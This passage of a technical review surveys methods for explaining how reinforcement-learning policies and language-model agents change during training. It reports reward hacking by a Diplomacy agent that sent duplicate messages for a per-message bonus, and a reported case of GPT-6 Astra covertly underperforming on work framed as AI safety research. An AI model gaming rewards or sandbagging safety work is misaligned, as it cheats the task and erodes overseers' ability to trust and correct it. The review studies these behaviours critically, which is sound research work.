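Shu and colleagues also asked whether the method removes unfaithful reasoning, in which the written steps don't support the answer. Among episodes with correct answers, those with negative scores more often contained unfaithful reasoning. GPT-4o classified the episodes, and its labels matched human judgements in 93 of 100 checks. But it also counted reasoning as unfaithful if it skipped steps, even when every written step was correct. Since the target solutions spell out their steps, a negative score may sometimes mean only that an answer was brief.

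### Effects that outlast one update

None of these scores measures a record's effects in later rounds. Suppose one record makes the highway car slightly more likely to enter the leftmost lane. Its immediate effect on tailgating is almost zero. In the next rounds, however, the car spends more time in that lane at high speed and learns to follow other vehicles closely. The scores attribute the tailgating entirely to the later records, although the car might never have collected them without the first one. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores lack a clear counterfactual interpretation, meaning that a score doesn't predict what would have happened without the record.

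Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, define the missing quantity. They imagine removing one use of a record from training, continuing through all the later rounds, and measuring how much the final target changes. To estimate this without retraining, they follow the resulting shift in the weights, $\Delta$, from one update to the next:

$$\Delta_{\text{next}}=\Delta-\frac{\eta}{b}H\Delta+B\,\Delta_{\text{start}}$$

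Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $b$ is the number of records per update. The matrix $H$ describes how the gradients of later records change when the weights shift, so the second term is the effect on later learning from the same data. $\Delta_{\text{start}}$ is the shift at the start of the round, when the policy collects new data, and $B$ describes how changes in that data alter the update. The inner product of the final shift and the target's gradient is the predicted effect.

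A record's long-term influence can differ from its immediate influence in sign as well as size. In Lunar Lander, some records that helped to steady the craft looked harmful within their own round but improved the policy several rounds later. Scores from a single round also tended to be too high for records from late in an episode.

To test the estimates, Liu and colleagues removed subsets of the data, retrained for two rounds with newly collected experience, and compared the actual effects with the predicted ones. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the predicted and actual effects ranked the subsets in the same order.

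| Scores based on | Ant, a four-legged robot | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | −0.031 | −0.063 |
| The record's own update | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| Later updates on the same data | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| Later updates and changes in the data | 0.192 | 0.218 |

Following a record through later updates clearly helps, but a correlation of about 0.2 is still weak. This may be partly due to chance in the retraining, since each repeat collects different data. At this accuracy, the scores can help filter thousands of records, but they are not reliable enough to attribute a habit to a single drive.

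Allowing for changes in the data added almost nothing, and Liu and colleagues conclude that this effect is small in the cases they studied. Their test is not strong evidence for that, because two rounds give a policy little time to move into new situations. The estimate also uses only the probability of each action in the state where the agent took it, so it leaves out how a changed policy reaches different states. That omission matters most in the leftmost-lane example. Liu and colleagues say that the effect may be larger elsewhere.

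Scoring records over more rounds makes filtering more effective. Their method, which uses up to five rounds, needed 42.8% less collected experience on average than ordinary training to reach the same performance on six tasks, and less than the one-round filter on every task. On two of the six, however, it took more running time than ordinary PPO because it trains on each batch twice.

To test whether a set of records caused the tailgating, an engineer can return to the earlier checkpoint and continue training without those records, letting the car collect new experience. The engineer should run this continued training with several seeds, both with and without the records.

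### Reading the learning signals

Some clues about a change are available without a gradient for every record. Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Black Box*, study agents that learn to attack a simulated computer network, which security teams can use to test their defences. Such an agent can raise its reward by repeating connections that don't advance the attack. Goel and colleagues therefore track how its Q-values and prediction errors develop during training. The prediction error compares an old estimate with what happened next:

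$$\delta=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

Suppose the agent's Q-value for using a stolen password is 4. It uses the password, receives a reward of 1 and reaches a state whose best action has a Q-value of 5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the error is 1 + 4.5 − 4 = 1.5, so the agent raises its estimate. If, between two checkpoints, this Q-value rises above the one for scanning the network, the analyst can see when the preference reversed and look up the steps with large errors around that time.

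These signals can show that an agent has settled on a few actions too early, before the problem appears in its reward. Goel and colleagues also found that prioritised experience replay, which engineers commonly use to speed up learning by training more often on records with large errors, can make learning worse in large networks.

The signals alone don't establish what caused a change in behaviour, although Goel and colleagues describe their framework as exposing causal mechanisms. Discovering a new computer could both produce large prediction errors and open up new forms of attack, so the errors could accompany a change in tactics without causing it. Comparing training with and without prioritised replay is a better test of cause because only one setting changes.

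### The smallest change that reaches a chosen return

COUNTERPOL doesn't use the training records at all. Deshmukh, Srivatsan and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, start with a finished policy $\pi_0$ and search for a similar one that achieves a chosen return $R$:

$$\min_{\pi}\ |J(\pi)-R|+k\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$$

$J(\pi)$ is the policy's average return. The KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how much the policy's action probabilities differ from the original policy's, and $k$ sets how heavily the search penalises that difference. The program runs the policy for a few episodes, adjusts it to reduce the total, and repeats until the return is close enough to $R$.

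In one test, a lunar lander with an average return of 50 started its descent slowly, then dropped quickly and landed near the right-hand flag. Under a new policy with a target return of 100, it descended more evenly and landed further left, between the flags. With a target of 150, it also slowed down before landing. With a target of 0, it fell freely and landed outside the flags. In another test, a two-legged robot walked with one knee on the ground. A higher target made it walk upright and faster, and a lower target made it kneel even more.

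These contrasts are easy to see, but the changes may not be the smallest possible. A strong penalty for leaving the original policy can stop the search from reaching a distant target. The program therefore regularly replaces $\pi_0$ with the latest policy and then penalises only the distance from that policy. Many small steps can then add up to a larger change than necessary. Starting from a CartPole policy with a return of 368, the search took about 1,340 replacements to reach a return of 250, but only 108 to reach 50. Several policies may also be equally close to the original, as Rachum and colleagues point out, and the search returns only one.

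Even the true smallest change would not explain how the original policy came about. It might show that landing further left is enough to raise the return, but the lander could have learned to land on the right because of its reward function, its early experience or its random seed. Deshmukh and colleagues call their setup non-causal. They also prove that when the target is the highest possible return, the search is equivalent to a standard form of reinforcement learning. In that case, COUNTERPOL shows how further training might change the policy.

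The result can still help an analyst decide what to trace. If a slower landing raises the lander's return, the analyst could define a behaviour measure for braking near the ground and look for the training records that lowered it.

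## Comparing stages of training in language-model agents

Language-model agents, like simulated cars, can earn equal reward and still behave differently. *Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026) compares two agents trained to carry out tasks in a computer terminal. Each episode is a long transcript that alternates between the agent's reasoning and commands and the terminal's output. Before reinforcement learning, both agents learned by imitating 50,000 recorded transcripts. One learned to predict only the reasoning and commands, while the other also learned to predict the terminal's output, which makes up about 45% of the text. Both then went through the same 135 steps of GRPO, the algorithm that scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task.

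For models with 8 billion weights, the two reward curves overlapped and ended at the same level, but the agents' entropy did not. Here entropy measures the unpredictability of an agent's next token:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

An agent that splits its probability equally between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 in these units. The entropy curves separated near step 20, and the agent that had learned to predict the output kept the higher entropy until the end of training. That agent wrote longer responses in the middle of training, but by the end both agents' responses were about the same length, so length would have been a poor guide to the difference in entropy. With models half the size, reward, entropy and length all differed at the end.

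An agent can have high entropy only because it gets into situations with many reasonable options. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues measured the two agents' entropy on their own transcripts (0.779 and 0.716) and then on a shared set of 200 transcripts (0.755 and 0.719). A little over half of the gap remains on the shared transcripts.

The difference affects how many tasks the agents can solve over repeated attempts. In the table, pass@k is the estimated share of 89 test tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts.

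| Agent (8 billion weights) | pass@1 before RL | pass@1 after RL | pass@16 before RL | pass@16 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned to predict actions only | 9.2% | 12.3% | 24.7% | 23.6% |
| Learned to predict actions and output | 7.9% | 11.0% | 22.5% | 27.0% |

Reinforcement learning made the action-only agent more reliable on a single attempt, but the number of distinct tasks it solved fell from 22 to 21. The other agent's total rose from 20 to 24. The other agent's extra entropy is mostly in the later parts of commands, where it chooses settings and file paths. In one task, it tried to start a virtual machine with 128 and then 512 megabytes of memory before succeeding with 1,024.

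Entropy alone doesn't explain the advantage. When Zhang and colleagues made the action-only agent's sampling more random to match the other agent's entropy, the agent solved no additional tasks. The gap of 3.4 points at sixteen attempts is also uncertain. The standard errors, 1.2 and 1.3 points, reflect variation across repeated attempts by the trained agents, not across training runs.

Transcripts from before and after reinforcement learning show a much larger change in both agents. The action-only agent issued an exact repeat of an earlier command about 46 times per transcript before GRPO and once afterwards. The other agent's count fell from 48 to about 1.

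Repeated commands are easy to count once someone thinks of doing so, but a change that nobody expected is much harder to find when an episode runs to tens of thousands of tokens. A person can watch a simulated drive in a minute or two but may need hours to read one of these transcripts. Two checkpoints are also no longer in the same state once they write different tokens, so their transcripts can't be lined up like two drives from the same starting position. A tool like UNIPO shows the learning signal on each token, but a habit such as promising peace before an attack extends over many messages.

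### Finding hypotheses in 6,400 games

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem using Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and break them. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open-weight model. The agent received 1 point for each supply centre it gained and lost 1 for each it gave up, and the reward included smaller terms for its position, for sending messages and for malformed commands. The agent improved in one training run but not in another. Each run had 25 batches of 128 games, so the two runs produced 6,400 trajectories, each about 50,000 tokens long. Most of the analysis uses 900 trajectories sampled from the successful run.

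Yan and colleagues looked for changes with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a language model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as royal titles. Their autoencoder has about 262,000 features and was built for Gemma 3 27B, a different model from the one they trained. They ran Gemma on the finished transcripts and used its features as automatic tags for the text. These tags can show that the agent began to write differently, but not what happened inside the agent's network.

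The search for changes has four steps:

1. The program cuts each transcript into overlapping pieces of 1,024 tokens and records up to 100 of the most active features at every token. It ignores text that the agent did not write.
2. For each feature, it reduces the whole transcript to one number. It does this in four ways: whether the feature was ever active, its highest activation, its average and its sum.
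3. It correlates that number with the training step, for example with Spearman's rank correlation.
4. A language model reads examples of the strongest candidates, explains each in words and rates how interesting and coherent it is. After discarding those that score below 3 out of 5 for interest, it groups features that describe similar behaviour.

Grouping features is the main addition to earlier work. A feature for the word "empire" gives little information by itself, but together with features for Napoleon and aristocratic titles, it suggested that the agent had begun to play the part of an emperor. Two of the four features in this group rose sharply at batch 13.

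Longer outputs could be one reason why about 60% of the features correlated positively with training. The sum of a feature's activations grows when the agent writes more, even if the behaviour is no more frequent per page. A count per thousand tokens would distinguish more frequent behaviour from longer output.

Yan and colleagues also used language models to summarise the games in stages. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised each game in about 10,000 tokens, then condensed each batch's 36 summaries into a single 10,000-token summary. Claude Opus 4.5 read the 50 batch summaries from both runs and proposed 14 hypotheses about how behaviour changed. Because this process reduces 1.8 million tokens per batch to 10,000, it preserves broad strategy better than details of wording. The summaries showed the agent turning increasingly against Germany, for instance, while the features picked up ultimatums and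 switches into foreign languages.

### Testing the hypotheses on language-model judges

A true hypothesis about training should help someone tell an early game from a late one. Yan and colleagues showed three language-model judges a 250-token passage from the first five batches and one from the last five, and asked which came later. The judges answered once without the hypothesis and once with it. A hypothesis passed if it raised accuracy with a p-value below 0.05 on a McNemar test, which counts only the pairs where the judge's correctness changed.

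Twenty-six of the 29 hypotheses from grouped features passed, compared with 9 of 20 from single features and 3 of 14 from summaries. The hypothesis about the imperial persona raised accuracy by 46.8 percentage points, and one about dividing the map into "your area" and "my area" raised it by 41.7.

These gains depend heavily on how the researchers drew the passages. They chose one passage because it showed the behaviour and drew the other at random. Suppose the agent mentions Napoleon in 2% of early passages and 10% of late ones. A judge picks the passage that mentions Napoleon as the later one, and guesses if both or neither do. With two random passages, this judge is right 54% of the time. If the late passage is instead chosen because it mentions Napoleon, the judge is right 99% of the time.

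The judge would do almost as well even if there were no trend. If Napoleon appeared in 5% of passages at both stages, the judge's accuracy would be 50% with random passages and 97.5% with a late passage chosen because it mentions him. A large gain in accuracy therefore shows only that the judge recognises the behaviour and follows the hint. Evidence that the behaviour became more common has to come from its correlation with training step.

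Yan and colleagues compared chosen passages with random ones. The average gain for features was 8.0 points with chosen passages and 7.0 with random ones, and for summaries it was 8.3 with both. These averages are reassuring, but they are far below the gains of 34 to 53 points reported for the leading grouped features, and the paper doesn't show how many of the 26 would pass with random passages. It also cites the judges' closer agreement when they have a hypothesis as a sign of a real signal, but three judges given the same hint and a passage selected to match it would agree anyway.

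The low score for summaries, 3 of 14 against 26 of 29, may also partly reflect the size of the tests. One summary hypothesis raised accuracy by 26.7 points but had a p-value of 0.653. With 50 pairs and three judges, a gain that large would be significant however the answers fell. The researchers probably tested this hypothesis on far fewer pairs, perhaps because the summarising model had quoted few suitable passages.

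### Why hypotheses that experts liked failed to help people

In the first user study, three developers of the Diplomacy environment rated 54 hypotheses without knowing which method had produced them. They marked whether each hypothesis was clear enough to apply to new examples and whether it helped them understand the training. In the second study, 32 people took the same kind of test as the judges, first without hypotheses and then with them. They were right 48% of the time without the hypotheses.

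| Source of the hypotheses | Experts found them helpful | Experts found them clear | Average accuracy of people who used them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90% | 86% | 32% (6 hypotheses) |
| Grouped features | 85% | 83% | 57% (12 hypotheses) |
| Single features | 63% | 72% | Not tested |

The averages in the last column give each hypothesis equal weight. Accuracy over all 18 was about 48%, so the hypotheses made no difference on average. Some seemed to help a great deal, as everyone who used the one about spheres of influence answered correctly, and accuracy with the one about Germany was 89%. Others seemed to do harm, and nobody who used the hypothesis that the agent had less trouble submitting its orders chose the right passage.

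The experts and the test-takers had different tasks. The experts, who knew the environment fully and had three examples to look at, rated whether an idea was worth pursuing, not whether it was true. Their instructions gave a claim about increasing strategic deception as an example of a helpful hypothesis. When test-takers used the summaries' own hypothesis about increasing deception, they were right 25% of the time.

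Short passages also make it hard to see the behaviours that summaries describe. To recognise deception, a reader must see both the promise and the later attack, but a few hundred tokens seldom include both. Features that describe rare behaviours have a similar problem. The hypothesis about foreign languages lowered accuracy to 20%, and several of its pairs contained no foreign language.

An irrelevant hint can't explain scores that low, because readers who ignore it should still be right about half the time. Either the hint led people to the wrong passage or the choice of pairs was unlucky. Each hypothesis had only five pairs and, judging by the total of 277 responses, about eight answers. The reported gains also compare every hypothesis with the same 48% baseline, although the study collected a separate baseline for each set of pairs, so a hypothesis with five easy pairs would look helpful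 even if it contributed nothing. The results are good evidence that expert approval doesn't guarantee usefulness, but weak evidence about any particular hypothesis.

### Reward hacking, an early warning and a prompt

The features also revealed a reward hack. The agent received 0.02 points for each message it sent during certain phases of the game, so fifty messages earned as much as capturing a supply centre, and it learned to send duplicates. While looking into this, Yan and colleagues noticed that the agent had also begun duplicating entries in its private diary, which earned nothing. The features for duplicate messages and duplicate diary entries rose together, and a plain text search confirmed both behaviours.

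They describe the diary entries as reward hacking that spread to a similar action. GRPO could plausibly cause this, because it gives every token in a trajectory credit for the total result. If games with many duplicate messages scored well, the update would also have reinforced duplicate diary entries in those games. Training without the message bonus could test this, as could scoring the influence of individual training records.

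Another feature, which tracked correct use of the command that ends a phase of the game, separated the successful run from the failed one. The successful agent learned to use the command and the other did not. The two runs' rewards were about equal until batch 9, but from batch 6 a simple classifier using 20 features could usually identify which run a game came from, and nearly all of its success came from this one feature. Yan and colleagues present this as an early warning. However, they found it after they knew how both runs had ended, and one run of each kind is too few to estimate how often such a signal would be a false alarm. Once the cause is known, counting uses of the command is also simpler than running an autoencoder.

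Finally, the researchers tested whether the behaviours helped a model play the game. They gave an untrained Qwen3 model, playing as France, a prompt with ten behaviours and three examples of each. It scored 43.65 on average, 14.2% more than the 38.20 it scored with the standard prompt. The paper reports ten games with each prompt, a t-statistic of 2.91 and a p-value of 0.006. But the published averages and standard deviations give 2.91 only with twenty games per prompt. With ten, the statistic is about 2.06, and the result is not quite significant at the usual 5% level.

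The comparison also doesn't include a second long prompt with ordinary strategic advice. The researchers attribute all ten behaviours to grouped features, but the advice to oppose Germany and to take calculated risks closely matches two hypotheses from the summaries. The test therefore can't show which behaviours helped, or which method identified the ones that did.

### Following one set of features through training

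To see what changes inside the trained model, an analyst has to apply an autoencoder to that model at each checkpoint. If each checkpoint gets its own autoencoder, the features can't be compared directly, because feature 500 in one may be unrelated to feature 500 in another. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* by training a single autoencoder on activity from the base model and all its checkpoints. They then freeze it and apply it to each checkpoint separately, so that a feature keeps the same meaning throughout.

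The drift of feature $f$ is the change in its average activation over a fixed set of $N$ prompts:

$$\Delta_f=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_{i,f}^{(T)}-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_{i,f}^{(0)}$$

Here $z_{i,f}^{(0)}$ is the feature's activation on prompt $i$ in the base model and $z_{i,f}^{(T)}$ is its activation at the last checkpoint. If the activations on four prompts go from 0, 0, 0.4 and 0 to 0.6, 0, 0.6 and 0, the average rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and the drift is 0.2. Du and colleagues measure the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, so all the checkpoints process the same text. This was impossible with the Diplomacy transcripts.

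The main model studied was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model trained on mathematics problems and saved every 50 steps. It received a reward only if its answer was correct and appeared inside a required marker. Over 600 steps, most of the drift occurred in about ten of 12,288 features. The features that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks, mathematical formatting and the start of new reasoning steps. Those that weakened responded to the objects and units in the problem and to connecting text. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 steps.

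This suggested that the model had mostly learned to present its answers in the required form. Du and colleagues checked by scoring each answer in three ways: whether it was correct and properly marked, whether it was correct regardless of format, and whether it had the marker at all. They also added the strengthened features' directions to the base model's activity, without any reinforcement learning:

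| Model | Correct and marked | Correct in any format | Marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Base model with features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Reinforcement learning more than tripled the model's rewarded score but barely changed its ability to find the right answer. Adding the features to the base model reproduced this effect, while adding random directions did not. According to the abstract, adding the features recovers around 80% of the gain, but in these figures the base model with the added features does slightly better than the trained model on all three scores. Judging by the confidence intervals, the test used only about 120 problems, so the differences between the last two rows could easily be due to chance. When the features were added at twice the strength, the model got nothing right in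 the required format.

After a further 2,000 training steps, the model answered 40.8% of problems correctly, regardless of format, compared with 30.0% for the base model in that test. Nearly every answer had the marker. If the model had only learned to add the marker, the share of answers that were both correct and marked would have risen from 5% to roughly 29.5%. It rose to 40.8%, so about a third of the gain came from solving more problems.

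Du and colleagues also found a group of features that the model needs for arithmetic. Removing them from a trained model lowered its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing formatting features changed accuracy by less than a point. Activating the arithmetic features in the base model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points gained in training. The features stayed active as the trained model wrote but faded in the base model.

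Du and colleagues conclude from these results that short reinforcement learning mainly draws out abilities the model already has. As further support, they took 29 problems that a related model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and found that the untrained version solved every one at least once when given 64 attempts at each. This test is lenient, since a model with only a 5% chance of success per attempt would have a 96% chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts. Worked examples in the prompt raised the untrained model's score on school problems from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the trained model's 76.0%. On harder competition problems, they raised it only from 36.0% to 45.2%, well short of the trained model's 61.4%.

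The conclusion may not extend to agents that act over many steps. In the terminal experiment, after reinforcement learning, the agent that had learned to predict output solved three tasks that earlier checkpoints had failed in 64 combined attempts per task. Du and colleagues studied only models with up to 7 billion weights, and their tests of what the features cause gave clear results only for the smallest model. Their abstract mentions a synthetic benchmark for detecting entirely new features, but the paper reports no results from it.

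The autoencoder also leaves about 52% of the variation in the model's activity unexplained, and changes in that part don't appear in the drift. Readings from the end of the prompt may miss changes that arise later in an answer.

The choice of prompts can also mislead. In one heavily trained run, answers to the training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9 while the reward stayed high, because the model had learned to write only the marked answer. It still wrote solutions of normal length on new problems, but an analyst who looked only at the training problems might have concluded that it had lost its ability to reason.

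### The same task under two descriptions

To find out which aspect of a task a behaviour depends on, an analyst can prepare two versions of the task that differ in only one respect and compare the model's results on them at different stages of training. A change in features or wording doesn't show this dependence.

OpenAI used this kind of design on several checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of its o3 model. Researchers trained two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader that scores the model's work prefers some feature of the code, and another authority prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The researchers then measured the difference in how often the two copies produced the feature. If one copy produces it in 70% of its answers and the other in 40%, the gap is 0.3. Any existing tendency to produce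 the feature raises both rates, so it largely cancels out. The model increasingly followed the grader's preference over the other authority's as training went on.

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) compares a model's performance on the same coding work when it is presented as research on AI safety and when it is presented as research on AI capabilities. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, the two versions had technically identical code and differed only in names, comments and documentation. OpenAI used hidden lists of graded items to measure how much of the work the model completed.

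In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the items under the safety description and about 16% under the capabilities description, according to the passages quoted by thezvi. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had essentially no gap. The code was the same under both descriptions, so its difficulty can't explain Astra's gap. The comparison between Astra and Sol is less controlled, because their training differs in much more than one way. OpenAI also tracked the gap during Astra's reinforcement learning and found that it grew from almost zero to 6 percentage points, IT之家 reports.

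Open refusals account for little of the gap. The gap was still 5 points without them and 4.7 after OpenAI also removed attempts in which the model's written reasoning stated a decision to withhold help. It fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI removed every attempt whose reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt. This links the lower scores to doubt but doesn't establish that doubt caused them. Something else about the safety description could have produced both, and the filter may have left a different mix of tasks on each side of the comparison. The filter also can't detect doubt the model never writes down, which is a serious limitation given how many reward hacks went unmentioned in Google's training run.

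OpenAI has not established why the gap grew during training. In some tests, one of the reinforcement-learning graders tended to rate covert underperformance above both open refusal and full completion, but the researchers could not determine whether this caused the gap to grow. They also suspected a data set used for supervised fine-tuning. Subtracting the weight changes associated with that data set from the finished model removed the gap, but further experiments did not show that the data set alone could explain Astra's behaviour.

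## Showing a comparison to people and testing whether it helps

An engineer who knows how two policies differ usually has to explain the difference to someone else, such as a manager deciding whether to release the new version or a driver deciding whether to rely on it. These people will see a few clips, a diagram or a paragraph rather than thousands of drives, so their conclusion depends on how the engineer presents the difference. The engineer is badly placed to judge that presentation because they already know what it is meant to show.

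### Choices in presenting a contrast

Suppose a driver complains that the car follows lorries too closely, and the team retrains it. Replaying the stretch of road behind the complaint will show whether the car now keeps its distance from that lorry. A stretch chosen at random will probably show both versions driving alike. If the team searches for the stretch where the two versions differ most, it may find a change unrelated to the complaint, such as the retrained car stopping at motorway entrances.

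*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022) suggests that the choice of situations shown affects how well people can recognise an agent's behaviour. People watched ten clips of an agent, then tried to pick out its behaviour when it started from a different room. They succeeded 4% of the time after random clips, 15% after clips of critical states and 36% after clips of counterfactual states, which take the agent off its usual path. The groups had only ten people each, and the gap was much smaller when people had to predict whether the agent would reach its goal (63%, 64% and 69%, in the same order).

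How much an explanation helps can depend on the moment it explains. Amitai and colleagues repeated their highway study with moments sampled at random from the car's drives. When a moment was uninformative, people who saw only the COViz video or only the reward bars did worse than a coin toss, although seeing both still helped.

The engineer also has to decide whether to show both policies or only the difference. Viewers who watch both cars on one screen can see everything but have to notice what matters themselves. A description of the difference, such as "the new car drives like the old one but brakes earlier behind lorries", is quicker to read but little use to someone who doesn't know how the old car drove.

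Readers may need to know the task well too. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) showed people altered Pac-Man images in which an agent would have acted differently. With these images, people correctly identified what mattered most to an average of 1.65 of three agents, compared with 0.8 without them. But they were no better at choosing which agent would score more points or survive longer. The paper suggests that they lacked the expertise to connect a strategy with its results. An aggressive agent can eat ghosts and outscore an agent that survives longer, but people often assume that the agent that survives longest will score the most.

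Finally, a contrast should answer the question the reader has in mind. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked "Why"*, gave 200 people short stories followed by a question such as why Sally opened the window. One group chose the foil that the questioner probably meant. Their choices correlated more strongly with what another group thought could have happened instead (0.82) than with what seemed most similar to the event (0.62) or what people had expected beforehand (0.58). A reader may therefore think of a foil only after the car has acted, so a forecast of what the reader expected can miss it. Language models are also unreliable at guessing the foil, so it is safer to ask the reader. GPT-5.2's most frequent foil matched people's in 10 of 15 stories, and the best of the four models tested matched in 12.

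### Judging whether an update helped

In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat studied people who had just corrected an agent and had to decide whether to keep the result. The agent moved around a small grid, where it gained 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green ball. It lost 2 points for a red ball, 3 for entering lava and 0.1 for every step.

In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent play on one board and marked the moments where they would have acted differently. The program then switched to a similar policy that agreed with as many of these corrections as possible, rather than training the agent on them directly. It chose from six policies that the researchers had trained in advance with different preferences. Participants then compared the old and new policies and kept one. The researchers warned them every time that an update could make the agent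 worse.

| Group | People | What they saw after each update |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 69 | A notice that the agent had changed, with no choice to make |
| Same board | 62 | Both policies on the board where they had given feedback |
| Random board | 76 | Both policies on one of 18 boards, drawn at random |
| Salient contrast | 73 | Both policies on the board where their scores differed most |

These 280 people remained from 308 recruits, after the researchers excluded those who gave no relevant corrections or failed an attention check.

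An update can improve a policy on one board and worsen it on others, so Solomon and colleagues gave each choice a local and a general score. The local score measured whether the chosen policy did better on the board where the person had given feedback, and the general score measured whether it did better on average over the 18 boards.

When an update had made the agent worse, 72.7% of choices in the salient-contrast group were correct by the general score, compared with 42.0% in the same-board group, where people saw the original board and accepted most of the harmful updates. The salient-contrast group also did slightly better on good updates, so suspicion doesn't explain the result, since it would have made people reject more good updates too.

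The original board was better for local judgements. When an update had helped on that board, 89.8% of the same-board group's choices were correct by the local score, compared with 77.7% with salient contrast. This also changes how to interpret the 42.0%. In the control group, 74% of updates improved the agent on the feedback board but only 65% improved it on average, so at least 9% helped on that board without helping in general. A person who watched one of those updates on the original board would have seen a real improvement and drawn too broad a conclusion from it.

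Across all updates, the salient-contrast group had the highest general score, significantly above the other three groups. The control group had no choice to make, so its score is the share of updates that helped, which is also what a person would get by accepting every update. People who saw the salient board did better than this, but the comparison doesn't show how well they would have judged an update from a notice alone.

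The significance tests treat each choice, rather than each person, as an observation. The test statistic for salient contrast against the same board is 24,771, but with one score per person it could not exceed 62 × 73 = 4,526. Several choices by one person are not independent, so the published p-values are probably too small. This is less of a problem for the harmful-updates result, because its test statistic matches 56 correct choices out of 77 and 29 out of 69, which is only about one choice per person.

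After the last round, participants chose whether they or the agent would play a game that determined their bonus. By then, the salient-contrast group had better agents than the control group, averaging 9.77 compared with 8.11 over the 18 boards. It was also the only group in which people who let the agent play had significantly better agents than those who didn't. This group let the agent play most often, but only the difference from the random-board group was significant.

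Satisfaction ratings hardly reflected these results, averaging 4.98 for the same board, 4.90 for salient contrast and 4.61 for a random board, with no significant differences. People rated the same board highest on the single question of whether the demonstration had shown how their feedback changed the agent.

### When the most revealing case misleads

The program needed the true score to find the salient board, because it looked for the largest difference under the same scoring rule that defined the right answer. A team that can calculate this already knows which policy is better and could say so. People are most useful as judges when the score leaves out something they care about, but in that case a program can't use the score to find the most revealing board. The team would have to rank situations by a substitute, such as a behaviour measure or the agents' own Q-values, which the DISAGREEMENTS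 program uses. The study doesn't show how much of the benefit would remain with a substitute.

A single extreme case can also mislead. Suppose the new policy scores 1 point more than the old one on 17 boards and 12 points less on an eighteenth. The new policy is better by an average of (17 − 12)/18, or about 0.28 points per board. But the salient board is the one with the 12-point loss, and anyone who sees only that board will probably reject the update.

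Whether this would be a mistake depends on what the 12 points stand for. The average is a reasonable guide if they are missed balls in a game, but if they stand for a collision, a careful reader may prefer the old policy despite its lower average, and would want to know how often that situation occurs.

The calculation that finds the extreme case gives the difference on every board, so it can also show when that case is misleading. If the largest difference has the opposite sign from the average, the engineer should show a typical board next to the extreme one and state the count, here 17 boards to 1. Even when the signs agree, the extreme case usually exaggerates the difference.

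### Complete and contrastive decision trees

All three demonstrations in the update study showed both policies, so the study compared situations and didn't test whether contrast itself helps. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) tested contrast directly. In each square of a 20-by-20 maze, its agent, Bob, moves up, down, left or right, or stays put. Participants read a decision tree, a diagram of yes-or-no questions that end in "leaves", and predicted Bob's next action.

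A complete tree gives Bob's action at every leaf. A contrastive tree compares Bob with Alice, whose policy participants had memorised. She moves up if her vertical position is below 10 and down otherwise, and stays put if something blocks that move. With $\pi$ for Bob's policy, the contrastive explanation in state $s$ is

$$e(s)=\begin{cases}\pi(s) & \text{if } \pi(s)\neq\pi_{\text{Alice}}(s)\\ \text{same as Alice} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

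Suppose Bob moves right when his horizontal position is below 5 and otherwise does what Alice does. The contrastive tree needs two leaves, while the complete tree needs five because it has to state Alice's rule, including what happens when something is in the way. If Bob instead always tries to move up, the complete tree needs only one leaf, but the contrastive tree needs three because it must separate the squares where Alice would also move up from those where she wouldn't.

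Narayanan and colleagues therefore chose policies that gave all four combinations of small (4 or 5 leaves) and large (9 or 10 leaves) trees. Each participant answered one question of each type in each combination and was told to put accuracy before speed.

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Response time | Perceived difficulty | Correct with complete tree | Correct with contrastive tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
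| Small | Small | No significant difference (p = 0.052) | Complete easier | 86% | 80% |
| Small | Large | Complete faster | Complete easier | 83% | 72% |
| Large | Small | No significant difference | No significant difference | 84% | 92% |
| Large | Large | Complete faster | No significant difference | 90% | 80% |

Complete trees were better on time or difficulty whenever they were no larger than the contrastive tree. When they were larger, they were not significantly worse. None of the differences in accuracy were significant, but with about 50 pairs of answers per row, the study could easily have missed a real one. The contrastive tree's 8-point lead in the third row, where theory predicts an advantage for contrast, may be real.

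Forgetting Alice's policy doesn't seem to have caused the delay, since 98% of participants answered a recall question about it correctly. But recalling a rule and applying it still takes effort. In the example with two leaves, a reader who wants to know what Bob does at horizontal position 12 and vertical position 6 first reaches "same as Alice", then has to recall Alice's policy, see that 6 is below 10, and check whether the square above is free. Half the questions with contrastive trees were designed to require these extra steps. Comparing them with the other half would show how much of the delay came from those steps.

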